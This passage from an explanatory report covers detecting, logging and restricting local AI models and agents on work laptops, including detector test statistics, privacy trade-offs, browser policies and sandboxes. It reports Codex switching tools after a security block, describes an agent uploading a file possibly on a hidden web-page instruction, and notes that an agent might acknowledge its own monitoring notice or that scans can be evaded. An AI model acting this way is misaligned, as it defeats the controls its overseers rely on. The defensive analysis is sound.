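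Agent Detector also reported all three AI components, while the behavioural rules reported only the MCP server. The median scan took 154 milliseconds. Hourly scans would use less than ten seconds of processor time a day, so processor load is unlikely to stop a company from scanning more often.

The perfect scores depend partly on how Canale and Soulis counted detections. Agent Detector missed two agents in two of their five runs each, so it made 56 of the 60 possible detections, or 93%. It also got credit for two agents without finding evidence that they were acting on the computer through a shell. For one, it found only a connection to an AI service, which the script with no tools also had. For the other, it also detected that the agent was controlling a browser. If evidence of a shell were required, the total would be 10 of 12. With administrator rights, Agent Detector found 11 of the 12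 agents under the original criterion, again with no false alarms.

### How much can nine workloads show?

A detector with a substantial false alarm rate could still pass nine tests in a row. If it wrongly flagged a share p of ordinary workloads, its chance of making no mistakes in nine independent tests would be (1 − p)⁹. This chance falls to 2.5%, the usual cut-off for one end of a 95% confidence interval, when p is about 34%:

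(1 − 0.336)⁹ ≈ 0.025

The result is therefore compatible with an actual false alarm rate anywhere from zero to about 34%. By the same method, finding 12 of 12 agents is compatible with an actual detection rate as low as 74%.

The difference matters because most laptops probably do not have an unapproved agent. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 laptops have one and the detector finds them all. If it also wrongly flagged 2% of the other 950 laptops, it would raise 19 false alarms, and 72% of all its alarms would be correct. At 34%, it would raise 323 false alarms, and only 13% of all its alarms would be correct. Agent Detector would have to pass about 370 workloads without a mistake to bring the upper limit below 1%.

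Those workloads would also have to be a fair sample of what people run. Canale and Soulis chose their nine to expose particular weaknesses, and a third of them were exact twins, which are probably much rarer in an office. The same behavioural rules would have had a different precision on a different mix. The test is good evidence that simple behavioural rules confuse agents with their twins, but it doesn't show how many false alarms a company would get.

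Canale and Soulis also corrected Agent Detector using some of the cases they tested it on. An early version flagged the git script because it treated any process with an AI service's address in its settings as connected to a model. The next version missed all four agents whose services used a CDN because it searched the DNS cache incorrectly. Canale and Soulis fixed both problems and reran the test, but they acknowledge that these five cases no longer show how the tool handles something new. Without them, only eight agents and eight ordinary workloads remain, so the false alarm rate could be as high as 37% and the detection rate as low as 63%.

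### Agents that are active only part of the time

Most of the synthetic agents were easy to find because they kept their connection and shell open throughout. Real agents often close idle connections and start a new shell for each command. Canale and Soulis imitated this with an agent that contacted Anthropic's service every ten seconds, closed the connection five seconds after each call and ran one short command per call. They scanned for it with Agent Detector 40 times at random intervals over about seven minutes, and the tool found it in 15 of those scans (37.5%).

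Repeated scans improve the odds. If each scan has the same chance of success and the scans are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.375)⁵ ≈ 0.90

Forty scans are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval is 23% to 54% for a single scan, which implies 73% to 98% for five scans.

The scans are not independent if they and the agent both follow a regular schedule. This happened in the main test, where Agent Detector found the same agent in three of five runs with ordinary rights and in none of five with administrator rights. The difference came from timing, not from the extra rights. The scans ran at almost the same moments in every run, and the agent happened to close its connection at about the time of the third scan. Scanning at random times would avoid this problem.

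A bigger problem is that the 37.5% applies only if the agent is working during the scan. If someone uses the agent for one ten-minute session, an hourly scan has a one in six chance of falling within it and about a 6% chance of finding the agent. Later scans that day don't raise that chance. With one such session a day at varying times, the chance of finding the agent within five days is about 28%.

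Agents that use a service behind a CDN are even harder to detect, because Agent Detector normally has to find the connection and a shell at the same moment. This happened in only 4 of the 40 scans. At that rate, five independent scans would find the agent about 41% of the time, even if the service's name were always in the DNS cache.

The name usually disappears within minutes. Canale and Soulis tested agents that each kept one connection open to OpenAI, Mistral, OpenRouter or Groq. Every connection lasted the full six-minute test, but Agent Detector could not identify any of them after 295 seconds, and it could identify connections to OpenAI for at most 55 seconds. An hourly scan could therefore miss an agent that keeps a single connection open for an hour, unless another program looked up the same service shortly before the scan.

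### What the test covered for local models

The DNS cache problem does not affect the detection of local models. A server such as Ollama normally keeps its port open while it runs, so even an hourly scan can find it. In the test, Agent Detector found a simulated local server and the agent using it in all five runs. Both behavioural rules missed them because neither program had a connection on port 443. Agent Detector also used the library's name to find the simulated runtime inside another process every time.

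Neither case contained a real model, so the test shows only that Agent Detector recognises the port number and the library name.

A port number is much weaker evidence of identity than an AI company's address, because any program can use it. If a developer ran an unrelated test server on port 11434, along with a script that connected to it and started a shell, Agent Detector would treat the script as a probable agent, as it did the simulated one. The behavioural-twin problem therefore returns for local models, at least until the detector checks which program owns the port or what that program has loaded.

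None of the nine ordinary workloads used a local runtime's port or loaded an inference library, so the absence of false alarms is almost no evidence of how often these two signs would mislead a security team. A better test would include unrelated software that uses the same ports and programs that load inference libraries for other purposes, such as speech transcription.

The test also left out models built into browsers. Agent Detector ignores connections from browsers because Canale and Soulis expect a company's web proxy to monitor them. A proxy can monitor someone using a cloud chatbot in a browser tab, but a web page that uses Chrome's built-in model makes no connection to an AI service, so neither the proxy nor this part of Agent Detector would detect it. One of the synthetic agents did control a browser, but the agent's own script, not the browser, connected to Anthropic.

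### Remaining blind spots

Canale and Soulis added three cases they expected to be difficult, and Agent Detector missed all of them. The first agent reached its model through an intermediary service that was not in the catalogue. The behavioural rules flagged this agent, but they would have flagged its twin too. The second agent ran for five seconds and finished before the scan. The third ran inside WSL 2, a Linux virtual machine built into Windows, whose processes do not appear in the lists the tool reads.

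The last two cases apply equally to local models. A short script can load a small model and exit between scans, and a model in a virtual machine or container would need monitoring inside that environment.

The catalogue also goes out of date as companies release new agents and change the addresses of their services. During the study, Canale and Soulis found that an earlier version of the catalogue was missing some of Anthropic's addresses. New agents can still trigger the general rules, but only if the tool recognises the service or runtime they use.

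Agent Detector is meant to detect agents that employees use openly, without knowing or thinking about the company's policy. Canale and Soulis do not expect it to stop someone who hides an agent, especially someone with administrator rights, who can switch the tool off. They suggest treating a missing report from a laptop as a warning sign, removing unnecessary administrator rights and combining the tool with network controls.

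### Evidence from real workplaces

No published field study seems to have measured how often a tool detects unapproved agents or wrongly flags other software. Microsoft's documentation for Defender's agent discovery gives no error rates. In November 2026, Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune* still described discovery as covering "supported" agents, which would exclude home-made ones.

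Security companies have published data on how often agents trigger rules designed to catch attackers, which is a related problem. Sophos's *When AI agents look like attackers* examined a week of records from Windows computers in June 2026. Rules against stealing credentials accounted for 56.2% of the hits on rules that blocked agents' actions, measured by the number of machines. In one case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download the Python installer from Python's official website using a Windows tool that attackers often misuse. When Sophos's software blocked this, Codex switched to another such tool, as a human attacker might.

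These rules respond to what a program does on the computer, so they could also catch an agent with a local model if it ran the same commands. But because they look for risky actions, they might never flag an unapproved agent that only edits documents. Sophos reports the shares of different kinds of alert but not how many agents caused none, so its data cannot show how many agents such rules would miss.

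The number of alerts can also overwhelm a security team. Intezer's *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026. Intezer classified 94.1% of them as noise, meaning legitimate activity that triggered rules written before agents existed. Another 5.8% were real security risks, according to The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026). Intezer classifies these as exposures, such as a coding agent running with its permission checks turned off, rather than confirmed attacks.

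Intezer sorted the alerts by whether they showed an attack or a security weakness, not by whether the company had approved the software, so the 94.1% figure is not a false alarm rate for finding unapproved agents. An analyst looking for attackers could treat an alert about an employee's unapproved but harmless agent as noise, while an analyst enforcing the company's AI policy could count it as a correct detection.

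Canale and Soulis propose a field study that could show how common unapproved agents are, how many are home-made, and how often Agent Detector flags ordinary software. Their laptop test could not measure these. After informing and consulting the staff, they would run the detector on a pilot group's computers for a few weeks without showing notices, and collect only total counts for each tool. To count the agents the detector misses, they would also need an independent record of what people had run.

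## What can be logged, and what does logging cost in privacy?

A company can use a detector to find out that a laptop has a local model, but it needs logs to learn what people use the model for. A log may show that the model ran, its prompts and answers, or what an agent did as a result. Different programs keep these records, so a company can easily have one without the others. Prompts are often the most sensitive, because people may type medical or financial details into a chat they believe is private.

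### What runtimes record by default

Ollama adds a line to its server log for each request. According to Splunk, which offers an add-on for collecting these logs, the line gives the client's address, the function it called, the result and the response time. In an older guide, Splunk turned on the debug setting in an earlier version of Ollama and found the full text of prompts in the log. Recent versions no longer log prompts or responses, for privacy and security reasons, so a company that wants to record them has to add its own logging to the application that calls Ollama.

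The log is easy to find because Ollama's *Troubleshooting* page gives its location on each operating system. On Windows, Ollama also keeps older logs in numbered files. On a Mac or Windows computer, the log is in the user's own folders, so the user or any program running with the user's permissions can delete it.

Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, tested how much of a conversation an investigator could recover from the disk. Murtuza used August 2025 versions of Ollama, llama.cpp and LM Studio (a desktop chat application built on llama.cpp), each on Windows and Linux virtual machines. For each program, Murtuza copied the disk before installation, ran a script of ten prompts, shut the machine down and then searched the disk.

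LM Studio saved all ten prompts and answers in readable files, with the time and the model's name. Ollama saved all ten prompts typed into its command-line chat, but no answers. Its history file also left out anything that other programs sent to Ollama, and agents normally use it that way. With llama.cpp, a prompt was saved only if the user included it in the command that started the program, because the command shell keeps a history. Prompts typed into llama.cpp's interactive chat left nothing on the disk, although an investigator might find them in memory while the program was still running.

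Ten prompts are enough for this kind of test, since a program either writes its prompts to a file or doesn't. Newer versions may behave differently, which is the larger uncertainty.

LM Studio stores data that its chat window doesn't show. Murtuza found separate files that record requests from scripts and other programs, and these can grow beyond 500 MB. The application may also keep copies of attached documents, even after the user deletes the conversation.

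#### Browsers and operating systems

Chrome has an internal page for debugging its built-in model. Google's *Debug Gemini Nano* (2025) shows an entry from the page's event log that contains the prompt as the model received it, including the developer's instructions. A bug had replaced the conversation with a meaningless string, but without the bug the entry would presumably have contained the user's words. Anyone using the browser can download the log as a file. Google doesn't say how long Chrome keeps these events, or whether it records them while the page is closed. Microsoft says that debug logging for the on-device model in Edge is an optional setting.

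Company administrators can see much less. Google's *Data processing for Chrome Enterprise* lists the logs available to them, most of which Google keeps for six months. These logs cover events such as visits to unsafe sites and attempts to share sensitive data. None of the listed logs records prompts to the on-device model, so administrators can't use them to see what a web page sent to it.

A Windows 11 privacy page lists the applications that have recently used Windows' built-in models and lets users choose which applications may use them, according to Microsoft's explanation, quoted in Windows Latest's *Windows 11's Text and image generation privacy page* (2026). The list goes back seven days, according to the tutorial *See Text and Image Generation Recent Activity by Apps in Windows 11*. It covers only the built-in models, so Ollama would not appear.

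| Where the model runs | Record that it ran | Record of prompts and answers | Who can read it, and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | A log line for each request | Prompts from its command-line chat only | The user, usually until someone deletes the files |
| LM Studio | Server logs, sorted by month | Both, in full | The user, until someone deletes the files |
| llama.cpp | Sometimes the shell's history | Prompts in the launch command only | The user, until the history fills up or someone clears it |
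| Chrome's built-in model | Event log on a debugging page | Prompts, in the same log | Anyone using the browser, for an unstated period |
| Windows' built-in models | List of applications in Settings | None in that list | The user, for seven days |
| Android's AICore | Google describes none | None after processing, according to Google | Nobody |
| Model inside an application | Up to the developer | Up to the developer | Up to the developer |

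An administrator of the computer can usually read the user's files too, and log-collection software can copy them to a central server.

#### Guessing at content from response times

Splunk's add-on includes sample rules meant to detect attacks from Ollama's logs without access to any prompts. One is for detecting attempts to make a model ignore its safety restrictions, on the theory that such prompts are long and complicated and so take longer to answer. It flags any source that makes more than 170 requests within ten minutes that each take more than 30 seconds.

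A person who sends one request at a time can send at most 20 such requests in ten minutes, so the rule would not catch someone attacking a model by hand. Splunk developed the rule with data from an automated attack tool and warns that response times vary with the model and the hardware. On a slow laptop, an innocent request to summarise a long report could easily take more than 30 seconds.

### Reconstructing what an agent did

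The runtime has no record of an agent's actions, because the agent program carries them out. Some agents keep their own logs, but a home-made script may not. The operating system can fill part of the gap. Sysmon, Microsoft's logging tool, writes an entry whenever certain things happen on a Windows computer. Canale and Soulis single out three types:

- Event 1 records that a program has started, with its command line and the program that started it.
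- Event 3 records a network connection and the program that opened it.
- Event 22 records that a program has looked up the address of a named website or service. An administrator has to enable this one.

EDR products collect similar records, including those of programs that run too briefly for an hourly scan to catch. Canale and Soulis suggest, but did not test, a rule that flags a program that looks up an AI service and then starts a command shell. The company would have to transmit and store many events, and these would not show which agents someone had installed or configured but not yet run.

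The suggested rule would miss an agent that uses Ollama, because a program does not need to look up a name to reach 127.0.0.1. Sysmon would instead log a connection to port 11434 (event 3), unless the company has configured it to ignore loopback connections to save space. Running a model inside the agent's own process produces neither a lookup nor a connection. Sysmon can also log the libraries a program loads, which may reveal the runtime, but this adds many more log entries.

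#### An example

Suppose an employee has written an assistant in Python that uses a small model in Ollama and can fetch web pages and run commands. The employee asks it to summarise a supplier's web page. Afterwards, Sysmon and Ollama's server log contain these entries:

| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:14:02 | Event 1 | PowerShell starts python.exe to run assistant.py |
| 10:14:20 | Event 3 | python.exe connects to 127.0.0.1, port 11434 |
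| 10:14:26 | Ollama's log | A chat request from 127.0.0.1 finishes after 6 seconds |
| 10:14:27 | Events 22 and 3 | python.exe looks up the supplier's website and connects to it |
| 10:14:41 | Ollama's log | Another chat request finishes after 13 seconds |
| 10:14:42 | Event 1 | python.exe starts a command shell |
| 10:14:42 | Event 1 | The shell starts curl, a file-transfer program, with a command to upload prices.xlsx |
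| 10:14:43 | Events 22 and 3 | curl looks up an unfamiliar file-sharing site and connects to it |

An analyst can start with the connection to port 11434, which shows that python.exe was using the model. Sysmon gives every process a unique identifier and records its parent's, so the analyst can follow the chain from python.exe to the shell and then to curl. Ollama does not log which program made each request, so the analyst has to match its log entries by time.

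The result is strong evidence that the assistant started the upload, since the command began one second after the model's second answer, but it does not show why. The web page may have contained a hidden instruction, or the employee may have asked the assistant to send the supplier a price list. Only the prompt would show which, and Ollama did not keep it. These entries also don't show how much data left the laptop, so the analyst cannot tell whether the upload succeeded.

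### Did the user or the agent do it?

All the Sysmon entries in the example contain the employee's account name, because the assistant runs with the employee's permissions. The chain of processes still distinguishes the assistant's actions from the employee's. If the employee had typed the upload command, PowerShell would have started curl directly.

A program's parent process often doesn't show whether the user or an agent started the program. A code editor may start the same shell for a command the user typed and for one its built-in agent chose. An agent that controls the screen opens programs by clicking on them, so the desktop appears as their parent, as it would for a person. An agent can also schedule a script that Windows starts overnight, long after the agent has closed.

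Canale and Soulis ran into a version of this problem in their own experiment. They ran their tests with an AI coding agent, and Agent Detector attributed one of the test's MCP servers to that agent. The attribution matched the chain of processes but was wrong for the experiment. They fixed this by starting each test through a small program that exited immediately, which broke the chain. Someone could hide an agent's actions from a periodic scan in the same way. Continuous logs would work better because they would still contain the entry for the small program.

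Even a running agent may not be in use. On the same laptop, Agent Detector reported background services from Claude Desktop and OpenAI's Codex as active, but these services run even if nobody opens the applications.

Giving each agent its own identity would help IT staff tell its actions from the user's. Microsoft is introducing an agent ID in Windows partly for this purpose. The ID should remove the ambiguity for agents that use it, but a Python script started from an employee's terminal would normally still run under the employee's account. An ID also cannot show whether the user asked for a particular action.

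### How much should a company collect?

Privacy is one of the main selling points of local models. Google's *About Android AICore* tells phone users that local processing will "always keep your data fully private on your device". If an employer copies every prompt to a central server, the AI provider still receives nothing, but employees lose that privacy at work. The server also becomes an attractive target for attackers because it holds everyone's prompts.

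A company could instead collect only metadata, such as which program ran, when it ran and what connections it made. This is much less intrusive, but Canale and Soulis acknowledge that even one entry per agent per hour adds up to a timeline of when a person works with the agent.

The argument for collecting content is that some attacks are visible only there. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that monitoring software search prompts and retrieved documents for signs of prompt injection, such as phrases that tell the model to ignore its earlier rules. The software would also check whether a tool that should return plain data has returned instructions. In the example above, a check like this might have found the hidden line on the supplier's page.

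Several of the signals that Zhang and colleagues propose can be logged without storing the text. A program on the laptop could record a document's source and its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the document does. It could also count invisible characters, which attackers use to disguise words, or check whether a tool's answer is unusually long or contains unexpected fields. It could then send only the results. Their position paper covers AI applications in general and does not measure how many attacks these signals would catch on a laptop.

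Another option is to keep the content on the device and read it only after an incident. LM Studio already works much like this, though for the user's convenience and not for security. However, the user, or malware with the user's permissions, can change or delete the record, and anyone who steals an unencrypted laptop can read it.

| | Metadata only | Content kept on the device | Full central capture |
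|---|---|---|---|
| What the company could learn about the upload | Which program sent the file, and when | Why the agent sent it, if the record survives | Why the agent sent it |
| Who could read the employee's prompts | Nobody at the company | Investigators with access to the laptop | Anyone with access to the central log |
| Main weakness | It cannot show the reason for an action | The user or malware can delete it | One breach exposes everybody's prompts |

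Companies that capture prompts usually restrict access to them. Splunk says the industry treats prompts and responses like the body of an email, which only certain people or applications may read.

Full capture is also hard with local models, because the application that builds the prompt has to support it and an employee who dislikes the logging can switch to a runtime that keeps no logs. Keeping a few weeks of content on the device seems a reasonable compromise for an agent that can run commands, since an investigator may need to know what led to a harmful action. Logging prompts for a feature that only rewrites paragraphs would intrude on the employee's privacy just as much and would rarely help an investigation.

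### Should a company tell users when it finds an agent?

Agent Detector collects only metadata. It doesn't read prompts, conversations or the contents of files, and it estimates how recently someone used an agent from the modification date of the agent's history folder. It removes passwords and keys from the command lines it records and shortens web addresses to the hostname. It has to read some programs' settings from memory, where it may encounter account keys. It doesn't store these keys, but Canale and Soulis warn that EDR software may mistake reading the memory for an attack.

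When the tool finds an unapproved agent with at least medium confidence, it opens a window on the user's screen that lists the AI tools found, links to the company's AI policy and gives a contact address. The window has no close button, so the user has to tick a box and accept. The tool records the acknowledgement and which version of the text the user saw. The window returns at every scan, normally once an hour, for as long as the tool detects the agent.

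The acknowledgement is weaker evidence than it looks. Canale and Soulis point out that any program running under the user's account can write the same entry in the Windows log. An agent that controls the screen might also tick the acknowledgement box that concerns the agent itself.

In deployment guidance quoted by Canale and Soulis, Microsoft says that "end users are not notified or affected" when Defender adds their agents to its inventory.

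The case for the notice is that most people with an unapproved agent mean no harm. They may not know that the company has a policy or offers an approved alternative, and a timely message can tell them about both. Canale and Soulis also worry that heavy-handed control pushes people towards personal devices, where the company sees nothing.

Silent monitoring also has advantages. It does not interrupt anyone's work, a false alarm reaches only an analyst, and an employee who is deliberately stealing data gets no warning. People may also learn to click through an hourly window without reading it, and Canale and Soulis list this fatigue among the problems to study. They recommend a silent trial so that the company can correct false alarms and finish its list of approved tools before anyone sees a notice. They have not yet measured whether the notice changes what people do.

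### What does the law require?

In the European Union, an employer that monitors staff devices must comply with the GDPR. Canale and Soulis expect most employers to rely on their legitimate interest in protecting their computer systems as the legal basis, though public authorities cannot use this basis for their official tasks. Consent is rarely valid at work because employees can seldom refuse freely. A ticked box in Agent Detector's notice therefore shows that the company informed the person but doesn't establish that they agreed.

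The employer may collect only the data it needs and must tell employees about the collection. It must also assess the effects in advance if the monitoring is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Canale and Soulis advise companies to assume that hourly scans of every laptop need this assessment. These duties still apply if the records leave out names, since a laptop usually has one user. The employer also has to decide how long to keep the records and who may search them.

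These rules do not make silent discovery unlawful in itself. An employer can explain the monitoring to all staff beforehand and then run it without on-screen messages, but a pop-up notice does not replace that general explanation.

French law is more specific. An employer may not collect personal information about an employee with a tool it has not disclosed beforehand. In companies with at least 50 employees, it must also inform and consult the works council before introducing technology that can monitor staff. Canale and Soulis report that France's data protection authority, the CNIL, generally considers permanent surveillance excessive and expects employers to check for a less intrusive method. Under that test, collecting full prompts centrally would be hard to defend if metadata would serve the same purpose.

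The EU's AI Act gives employers another reason to inform people. Since an amendment in July 2026, it has required organisations that provide or deploy AI systems to support their staff's understanding of AI. Canale and Soulis think a notice about the company's policy would help with this. They do not claim that an employer counts as the deployer of a tool that an employee installed without permission.

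Outside the EU, the duties can be narrower. New York State's Civil Rights Law, for example, requires private employers to give new employees written notice of electronic monitoring and get their acknowledgement. The rule covers telephone calls, email and internet use, so it is less clear whether an employer must give notice before logging prompts that never leave the laptop.

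## How can a local model be turned off or blocked, and what does that achieve?

A company can try to remove a local model instead of logging what people do with it. This is easy if the model came with the browser, since Chrome and Edge both have a policy that deletes it. It is harder if an employee installed the model, because the company has to block software that may look like any other program.

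### The user's switch

Chrome has a setting called "On-device AI", which is on by default. Kerns reports that when a user turns it off, Chrome deletes the model and stops downloading it. If the user turns the setting back on, Chrome has to download the model again before the features that need it will work.

Google warns that deleting the file by hand neither turns off the features nor prevents future downloads, so Chrome fetches another copy when something needs the model. When vvanglro hulk asked in October 2025 how to stop the model from returning, Steiner replied that there was no way. Chrome did not yet have the user setting, but companies could already block the download with a policy.

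The setting can also block the model for people who want it. In May 2026 a web developer described losing access to the model in Chrome 148 (Li, 2026, *The LLM has suddenly become unavailable*). The setting was off, though Li did not remember changing it. Steiner suggested that Google might have made a mistake when introducing the setting. Li turned it on and called the built-in AI functions from Chrome's developer console, which started a new download.

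Microsoft was still testing a similar setting for Edge in October 2026. In *Microsoft may finally let you turn off some of Edge's AI*, Vivek (2026) reported finding it in Canary, the browser's experimental version, but it was unclear which features the setting would turn off.

### The organisation's policy

Administrators can allow or block the local model in the browsers they manage by setting a policy. The policy is called GenAILocalFoundationalModelSettings in both Chrome and Edge. A value of 0 allows the model and 1 blocks it.

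| | Chrome | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms | Windows, macOS and Linux | Windows and macOS from version 132, Android from version 147, not iOS |
| If nobody sets the policy | The browser downloads the model automatically | The browser downloads the model automatically |
| If the value is 1 | No download, and the browser deletes any existing model | No download, and the browser deletes any existing model |

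The Edge column comes from Microsoft's *Settings for GenAI local foundational model*, which also says that the policy takes effect without a restart. For Chrome, Google's *Chrome 125 release summary* already mentioned the policy in 2024, but an administrator could easily have missed its purpose because the entry appeared under "Chrome bandwidth updates" and referred only to a new way of updating "certain Chrome components".

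News coverage is less reliable on these details. Windows Report's *You Can Now Block Automatic AI Model Downloads in Edge and Chrome* dates Chrome's support for the policy to version 147, about two years too late. It also describes Edge as less likely to download the model by default, but according to Microsoft's documentation, the download is automatic.

Google's description of the policy seems to have changed. According to the text a participant in Li's discussion quoted in May 2026, Chrome deletes an existing model. A May 2025 version, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *GenAI local foundational model must be disabled* (2025), mentions only new downloads. Administrators with older copies of Chrome should therefore check whether the model's folder is gone.

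#### Policies that are easy to confuse with it

Chrome has a broader policy, GenAiDefaultSettings, that sets the default for many AI features at once. Google's list of the features it covers includes writing help, the tab organiser and AI Mode, but not the local model itself. A company that has used this policy to turn off Chrome's AI features may therefore still have a 4 GB model on every laptop.

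Another policy, ComponentUpdatesEnabled, can stop the download in both browsers, but it also affects updates to other browser components.

Microsoft's *Allow pages to use the built-in AI APIs* describes a narrower option for Edge, the BuiltInAIAPIsEnabled policy, available on Windows and macOS from version 138. If an administrator disables it, websites that try to use the built-in model get an error. This suits a company that wants to keep the browser's own AI features but doesn't want outside sites to run inference on its computers.

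According to Mozilla's *GenerativeAI*, one policy can turn off all of Firefox's generative AI features by default and stop users from changing that setting. Administrators can then allow individual features, such as link previews.

#### Where a browser policy applies

Companies can deliver these policies through their usual management software. For example, *Disable Automatic Download of GenAI Mode in Google Chrome* explains how to select Chrome's policy from a list in Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, without writing a script. Administrators can also set Edge policies on phones enrolled in device management, even if the user has not signed in to the browser.

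Chrome policies can apply to a computer or to a person's account. Google's *Set Chrome policies for users or browsers* explains that policies for enrolled browsers apply on managed computers whether or not anyone signs in. Account policies apply on any device where an employee signs in to Chrome with a work account, but Google notes that they do not apply to accounts from outside the organisation.

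On Windows, the policy is a value in the registry, the system's database of settings, so a user with administrator rights may be able to change it. Google's *Chrome 145 Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026) describe a feature that detects when someone has overridden a company policy on their own computer. It is part of the paid Chrome Enterprise Premium service, and Google still listed it as upcoming in March 2026.

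### What users lose with the model

The most important loss is local scam detection. Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2025) explain how it worked when introduced on desktop computers. If a page asked to take control of the keyboard, Chrome gave the page's content to the local model, which identified the brand the page claimed to represent and summarised the page's purpose. Chrome sent these results to Google's Safe Browsing servers, which made the final decision.

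Keyboard control is a useful warning sign of fake technical support pages, which Google's *Chrome Security* describes as filling the screen and disabling the keyboard and mouse so that victims panic and pay for help. A model can recognise the purpose of such a page even if the page is too new to be on any list of known scams.

Only people who have chosen Safe Browsing's "enhanced" protection get this feature. If they turn off the model, they lose one layer of protection but keep the rest of Safe Browsing. People with standard protection lose none by turning it off. The extra layer's value is hard to judge without knowing how many scams only the local model caught.

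If a company blocks the local model to protect its data, websites that switch to a server when the model is unavailable might send the same text to a data centre. The company would also have to restrict those websites or their cloud features to prevent this.

The policy also doesn't stop a web page from loading its own model and running it through general-purpose browser interfaces. One of these, WebGPU, lets a page compute on the graphics processor. Chrome 145 turns WebGPU off on Android phones in Advanced Protection Mode, a setting for people who want stronger security. Without WebGPU, many models would be too slow to be useful, though a page could still run a small one on the main processor. Turning it off also affects ordinary 3D graphics. Google gives the example of Google Maps, which has to use a slower method.

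### Windows, Apple devices and Android

Operating systems offer less direct control over their built-in models. Windows 11 has a privacy setting that controls which applications may use the built-in models, and administrators can enforce it by policy. This restricts access but may leave the models on the disk.

On Apple devices, a user can turn off Apple Intelligence as a whole, which makes the on-device model unavailable to apps that call it through Apple's framework. For managed devices, Apple has mostly provided restrictions on individual features, such as Writing Tools and Image Playground. Blocking Writing Tools does not necessarily stop other apps from using the model.

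Android apps reach Gemini Nano through the AICore system service, so blocking the model means disabling AICore or the apps that call it. Disabling AICore would affect every app that depends on it. A company that fully manages a phone can disable many system apps, though the options vary by manufacturer. On an employee's own phone, the company usually manages only a work profile, a separate area for company apps, and has little control over the rest.

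### Models that people install themselves

No browser or operating-system policy removes a model that an employee has downloaded for Ollama or llama.cpp, so the company has to control which programs can run or where model files can come from. Both methods interfere with some legitimate work.

| Method | What it stops | Legitimate work it also stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application allowlist | Every program that nobody has approved, even under a false name | Trying new software, or running a program the employee has just written | A model inside an approved application |
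| Blocking known runtimes | Ollama, LM Studio and other named products | Testing models or processing confidential text offline | Less familiar runtimes, or one the employee has compiled |
| Blocking download sites | New downloads from Hugging Face or Ollama's library | Research that uses datasets and documentation on the same sites | Files already on the disk, or copied from a USB drive |
| Internal model catalogue | Unreviewed model files, if other sources are blocked | Work that needs a model nobody has reviewed yet | A backdoor in the weights that the reviewers did not find |

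An allowlist is the strictest of these methods. On Windows, Microsoft's App Control for Business can identify approved programs by publisher signature, hash or location, and it stops all others from starting. This is more effective than removing administrator rights, because Ollama's Windows installer does not require them.

General-purpose interpreters are the main difficulty. If a company approves Python, an employee can write a short script that loads a model. App Control also checks the libraries a program loads, so it can block an unapproved inference library such as ggml. But many scientific Python packages include unsigned libraries, and a strict rule would block those too. Data analysts would need exceptions, and each exception gives them another way to run a model.

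Intune can distribute an allowlist to enrolled computers. It can also mark software that the company installs through Intune as trusted, so administrators do not have to write a rule for each program. An allowlist works well in an office where everyone uses the same ten applications, but it is much harder to maintain for software developers, who may run newly compiled programs many times a day.

Blocking download sites is easier but less thorough. It does not affect Chrome's model, which comes through the browser's own update system, and it works on a home network only if the filter runs on the laptop. The block can also lead employees to less reputable sites, where files may be more likely to have been tampered with.

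With an internal catalogue, the company reviews a model once, stores a copy on its own server and lets staff download only that copy. Because the stored copy does not change when someone edits the original, this would have protected users from part of the GGUF attack that Düzgün found, in which the attacker changed the chat templates after uploading the models. The catalogue also gives employees an approved way to do their work, but somebody has to review new models quickly enough that people are willing to wait.

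A company that allows Ollama can still keep websites away from it. Since version 142, Chrome has asked the user before a public website connects to the local network or to a program on the same device. Version 145 made access to the device itself a separate permission, and version 147 extended the checks to two more types of connection, according to Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026). These checks make it harder for a web page to use a local model server without the user's knowledge, but they do not restrict other programs on the laptop.

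### Does a ban reduce the risk?

The main argument against a ban, which Canale and Soulis make against heavy-handed control, is that people will use AI anyway on devices the company can't see. An employee whose local model is blocked at work could photograph a document and give it to a chatbot on their phone. That would send the text to a cloud provider, whereas the blocked model would have processed it on the laptop.

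This is plausible, but Canale and Soulis raise it as a concern and have not measured it. A company's own figures could easily mislead it. For example, Google's planned report on AI use in Chrome counts visits to 60 predefined websites. If employees moved from a banned chatbot to a local model or a personal phone, visits would fall and the ban would appear to have worked. To test the argument, researchers would have to measure use on company and personal devices before and after a ban.

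The case for a ban is strongest on devices that handle very sensitive data and have a narrow purpose. US defence configuration rules require administrators to disable Chrome's local model on Windows. According to STIG Viewer, a computer fails the check if the policy is missing or set to anything other than 1. The security company Tenable includes the same rule in its library of automated checks (*GenAI local foundational model must be disabled*). The rule is rated medium severity and includes no stated reason, so it is evidence that a security-conscious organisation chose a ban but does not show that the ban prevented any harm.

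There are still good reasons for such a rule on a computer that controls machinery or holds classified files. The computer may not need a language model, and each extra program could introduce flaws. The usual objection is also weaker there, because the users have fewer reasons to want AI and may be unable to take the data elsewhere.

On an ordinary office laptop, a total ban is harder to justify. Removing a text summariser that has no tools prevents little harm, and employees may replace it with a cloud service. An agent that can run shell commands is a much greater risk, so a company could reasonably block unapproved agents while allowing an approved model for confidential text.

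None of these policies applies to a personal device that the company doesn't manage, except that a work account may bring some Chrome policies with it. The employee can avoid those by using another browser, a personal account or Ollama. The company can still block unmanaged devices from opening its email and files. This protects the data but doesn't control the model, and it can't stop someone from photographing the screen.

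## How can the operating system limit what a model reaches?

A company that allows local agents can still limit which files and network addresses they reach by running them in a sandbox, which the operating system enforces. To open a file, a program has to send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which checks the program's permissions and either opens the file or returns an error. The kernel doesn't examine the prompt, so the result is the same whether the model made a mistake, followed a hidden instruction or did what the user wanted.

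A sandbox is useful for small models, which can be unreliable and sometimes carry out planted instructions, as Xu and colleagues found. It limits the damage without making the model any better, but someone has to decide in advance what the agent needs to access.

### Microsoft Execution Containers

Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) on 2 June 2026. MXC is open-source software that developers build into their agents. The developer writes a policy listing what a program may use, and MXC translates it into restrictions that Windows, macOS or Linux can enforce. The policy has three main parts:

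- Files: the folders the program may only read, and those it may also change.
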